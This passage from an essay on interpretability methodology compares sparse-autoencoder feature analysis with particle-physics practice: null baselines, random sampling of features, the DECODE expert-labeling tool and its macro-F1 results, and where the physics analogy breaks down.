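- **The location of places.** A detector on the first-layer inputs of a Pythia model, before any further processing, already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After random layers, this dropped to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than that.

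The sentiment result does not mean that BERT ignores sentiment, because words such as "terrible" can still reveal a review's tone after random processing. The comparison removes whatever was already in the text and leaves what training added. This distinction is essential for a claim about what the network has learned, but unimportant to someone who only wants to flag negative reviews, because a working detector is useful wherever its information came from.

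The choice of baseline depends on the claim. Shuffling the labels tests whether a feature has any link with a property, and randomizing all the weights tests whether the result depends on training. Randomizing one block of layers shows what that block contributes. Similarly, Chen recommends publishing every explanation score beside the best score from a rule that never reads the explanation.

A null baseline cannot distinguish between two explanations that both fit. *Dead Salmons* gives the example of a tiny network in which two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. With either unit disabled, the other still produces the right output. One researcher could therefore report A as the mechanism and another B, both with perfect scores, and more data of the same kind would not settle the matter. Forcing one unit on while the input is off would test these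 explanations. If A is forced on, the output comes on, which contradicts the explanation that includes only B, and forcing B on contradicts the explanation that includes only A.

The paper exempts exploratory work from these requirements, since the purpose of such work is to suggest hypotheses. The look-elsewhere review similarly treats physics programs that search for anything unusual as a way to find candidates, which physicists must then test on independent data. Interpretability researchers can reasonably combine inspection with statistics in the same way. They can look at whatever seems interesting, write down a specific prediction, and test it on texts that played no part in suggesting it.

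### Keeping a random sample

Nautilus' *Discovering the Expected* describes the last stage of the ATLAS trigger, which kept about 400 events a second and discarded the rest. Physicists also record a small share of collisions at random or with a very loose trigger to check what the main triggers reject.

The equivalent in interpretability is to inspect some features or conversations that no score or detector has selected. Such a sample gives a fair picture of common problems. But if a person inspects 100 random features and finds none faulty, as many as 2.95% of all features could still be faulty, because at that rate a sample of 100 would include no faulty features about one time in twenty. In an SAE with 262,144 features, 2.95% is about 7,700 features.

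Random samples are much worse at finding rare kinds of feature. A kind that makes up 1 in 10,000 features would have about 26 examples in this SAE, but only about a 1% chance of appearing among the 100 sampled. For a 95% chance of seeing one, a person would have to inspect nearly 30,000 features, which would take about 600 hours at 50 an hour.

The same limit applies to detectors. In the earlier example, 100 of a million conversations had the property and the detector missed five. A reviewer who read 1,000 random unflagged conversations would almost certainly find none of them. That result would be consistent with up to about 3,000 missed cases, so it could not show that the detector works. Reading the sample could still reveal a common kind of misbehavior that nobody had thought to label.

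Interpretability researchers can recover every activation by running the model again, as long as they keep the input and the model. This lets them go back to a feature that nobody inspected, an advantage over physicists, who cannot recover a collision that their trigger discarded. Interpretability researchers lose this advantage when a company deletes conversations or retires a model.

### People checking an automated process

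Many physicists at a 2009 conference were uncomfortable with the growing use of neural networks to find signals. *Moriond 2009, QCD and High Energy Interactions* (2009), a summary of the meeting, suggests also showing a simple analysis if the network improves the significance by only about 20%, because readers will probably find the simple analysis just as convincing. If the network doubles the significance, physicists should find out what it is using.

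DECODE, the tool by Kim and colleagues, is an attempt to put people back into automated interpretation in this way. A low score for an explanation does not reveal whether the explanation is bad or the feature has no clear pattern. DECODE shows an expert 20 examples for each feature, drawn from four levels of activation, with explanations from three language models and three scores for each explanation. The expert works through three questions:

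1. Do two similar features divide one concept arbitrarily?
2. If not, do the explanations fit the examples?
3. If they do not fit, did the explanations miss a pattern in the spelling or the context, or do the examples have no pattern?

A classifier trained on the expert's answers labels the remaining features. The tool first gives the expert typical features, then ones the classifier labels with low confidence, and finally ones that several classifiers label differently.

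Three experts each spent about two hours on an SAE with 16,384 features. One noticed that one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while another responded to "state". Both explanations were accurate, so scoring each feature separately could not have revealed that the division between them was arbitrary. All three experts concluded that the most common failure was a feature with no clear pattern, which suggests retraining the SAE instead of rewriting the explanations. But an expert may also miss a pattern that the examples do not show, as with neurons that anticipate the next word.

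To evaluate the labels, one of the researchers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8 and without seeing the experts' labels, made a reference set of labels for the 233 features that at least one expert had labeled by hand. The measure was macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the five categories and averages the five scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
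|---|---|
| Score thresholds, without a person | 0.36 |
| One expert plus the classifier | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert's labels made by hand | 0.60–0.65 |
| The classifier's labels | 0.23–0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The experts' sessions identified 67% to 87% of the features with no clear pattern. The score thresholds identified only 10% and classified most of these features as well explained, but they were better than the experts at recognizing features that were well explained.

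The classifier was the weak part. One expert labeled six features by hand as having explanations that missed a spelling pattern, and the classifier extended this to 1,187. It extended another expert's three to 70. The combined score of 0.62 measures the experts' own judgement, not the quality of the labels on the other 16,151 features, because every feature in the reference set had been labeled by hand by at least one of them. The score therefore does not show that three experts solve this problem. The labels on the other features could be better than 0.23 to 0.29, since DECODE deliberately sends experts difficult cases. Checking a random sample of the features that the classifier had labeled confidently, as one expert suggested, would help to settle this.

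The order in which people saw the evidence also mattered. One expert read the summary of the three explanations before the examples and later had to reverse three labels. The other two formed their own idea from the examples first and did not have this problem. Kim and colleagues recommend that tools enforce this order, which would be a simple form of blinding.

### Where the comparison with physics fails

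The comparison between interpretability and the two traditions of particle physics is an analogy, not an established position in the field. Others have drawn related analogies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers have to posit and discover features "like subatomic particles in physics". The LessWrong forum post *Interpretability through two lenses* associates physics with the search for general principles and biology with attention to complexity. *Dead Salmons* and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) both take their main lesson from neuroscience, and the latter proposes five principles for inferring mechanisms.

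Interpretability researchers have some advantages over physicists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that these researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and change any part of the network at any moment. For example, a researcher can remove one feature and rerun the network on the same sentence, whereas the Gargamelle team could not take the neutrons out of an event and watch it again.

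But this abundance of data makes statistical significance easy to achieve. If two groups of texts differ in a feature's average activation by only a hundredth of a standard deviation, 500,000 texts in each group are enough for an expected significance of five sigma. Such a difference may be real but useless. Researchers therefore need to report an effect's size as well as its statistical significance.

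Interpretability also lacks a theory of the background. *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (2021) explains that physicists could fix their Higgs analysis in advance because they had reliable predictions of both the background and the signal. *A Step Toward Interpretability* (2025) likewise lists an underlying theory and nearly perfect simulated data among the advantages of particle physics. A physicist's simulated background includes every known process and omits only the new particle, whereas a network with random weights lacks everything that training produced. A deception feature could therefore score higher in the trained network because that network represents deception, or because it represents dialogue or grammar. Distinguishing these explanations would require a comparison network that differs only in lacking deception, and nobody has a general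 way to make one.

Physicists searching for the Higgs boson also agreed on what they were looking for, but according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

Finally, the analyst may be a language model much like the one under study. Antiproton counters and photographic emulsions worked so differently that they were unlikely to share an error. The three models that write explanations in DECODE are much more alike. If each misses a certain pattern 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will miss it in 0.8% of cases. If they share the same weakness, the figure is 20%, and their agreement provides no evidence. A null baseline does not help here, because an analyst that cannot recognize a pattern will report nothing in either the trained network or the random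 one.
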